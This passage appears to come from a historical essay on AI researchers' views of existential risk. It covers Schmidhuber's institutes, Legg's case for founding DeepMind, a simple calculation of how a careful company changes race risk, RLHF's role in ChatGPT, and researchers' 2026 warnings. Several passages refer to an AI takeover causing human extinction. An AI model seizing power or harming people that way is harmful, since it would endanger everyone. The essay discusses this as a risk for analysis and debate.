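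### IDSIA, NNAISENSE and KAUST

Schmidhuber became a director of IDSIA in 1995. In 2014 he and several colleagues founded the company NNAISENSE, whose stated aim was to build the first practical general-purpose AI. In a more modest early project with the carmaker Audi, it trained a model car to park itself. In 2021 he became director of the AI Initiative at KAUST, a science university in Saudi Arabia.

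He mostly describes the purpose of AI by listing its uses. In *Human Beings Will Become Less Important*, an interview with Kreye, he mentions detecting cancer, modelling membranes that turn sea water into fresh water, and improving solar power. This fits his belief that nearly all AI research is meant to help people, but a university in a hot, dry country would have good reasons to work on water and solar power whatever its director thought about extinction.

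IDSIA did some work on the safety of self-improving machines. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher there, won a grant of about $197,000 from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, three years before Hutter won his. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), he, Kristinn Thórisson and Schmidhuber proposed that a machine should improve itself through many small changes while teachers test what it has understood. They hoped this would produce a trustworthy and benevolent agent without the proofs that a Gödel machine needs. Schmidhuber had called it hopeless to guarantee that all AIs would be friendly, but he was evidently willing to work on making a friendly one.

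One grant and one paper are far less than DeepMind's record, and they do not establish that IDSIA had a lasting safety programme. Whether NNAISENSE or KAUST has had one remains unclear. Schmidhuber's stated goal of building general-purpose AI does not settle the matter, because it is compatible with a large safety programme or none.

Schmidhuber's former students and colleagues are not all optimists about AI risk. He co-advised the thesis in which Legg warned about superintelligence. Julian Togelius, a postdoctoral researcher at IDSIA in the late 2000s, is sceptical of the risk for his own reasons. His 2023 essay, *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?*, mocked the usual argument for an AI takeover by making a similar case about a video game. The best-known former student is Sepp Hochreiter, whose 1991 thesis under Schmidhuber contained the roots of the widely used long short-term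 memory network. That work has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction, so it doesn't show which side he is on.

### Why people who feared AI built it

Legg ranked AI as the century's greatest danger, yet he helped found DeepMind, one of the leading companies building it. Part of the explanation is that he thought human-level AI might be close, which gave him a reason both to fear it and to try to build it. People who thought it was centuries away had no reason to do either. Schmidhuber also thought it was close and, though he was not afraid of it, co-founded NNAISENSE to build it. NNAISENSE moved more slowly than DeepMind, probably more because it never had Google's money than because of any difference in fear.

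Legg also had reasons for building AI despite the danger. He thought somebody would build it anyway, and that nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it worked. In "Funding safe AGI" he wanted safety researchers to be close to the leading team, as they later were at DeepMind. He also expected a capable and ethical machine to do enormous good.

Critics reply that a careful company can make a race faster. The effect on risk depends on how much faster. Suppose that five companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first and that each would carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a more careful company with a 10 per cent risk takes the place of one of them, the overall risk falls to

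$$\frac{4\times 30\%+10\%}{5}=26\%$$

But if the careful company's arrival leaves everyone less time for safety and raises the other four companies' risk to 36 per cent, the overall risk rises to 30.8 per cent. The careful company helps only if the others' risk stays below 35 per cent. Nobody has measured these quantities for DeepMind, so neither Legg nor his critics can use this arithmetic to prove their case.

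There is some evidence that DeepMind did encourage competitors. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. In 2021 several people who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Each group believed it would be more careful than the company it was competing with, and all three companies became leading developers.

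Safety research can also speed up the race directly. Leike and others at OpenAI used human feedback, the method Legg had helped develop for controlling AI, to train a model to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, built with the same method, set off the commercial rush of 2023. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the backflip paper, argued that year that the research was still worthwhile on balance. He said that chatbots would probably have become popular soon anyway, and that researchers needed a working method before they could study its failures. Both claims are plausible, but the method clearly made AI easier to sell.

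DeepMind did hold back at times. Ibrahim told Henshall that it had a system similar to ChatGPT but chose not to release it because it tended to get facts wrong. If the system, called Gopher, dates from 2020, it preceded ChatGPT by nearly two years. OpenAI released its own system anyway, and Google soon followed with a chatbot. Critics who want an enforced halt can point to this as a case where restraint by one company was not enough. Legg could answer that it also shows that little would have changed if DeepMind had never existed.

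Some DeepMind researchers have since sided with the critics. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left after raising concerns about the pace of development. Chughtai warned that AI might be advancing faster than alignment research, and Engels said advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) describes a former employee's warning that time to prevent this might be running out. The article appeared the day before Legg's institute opened with a promise to debate how to build AGI safely.
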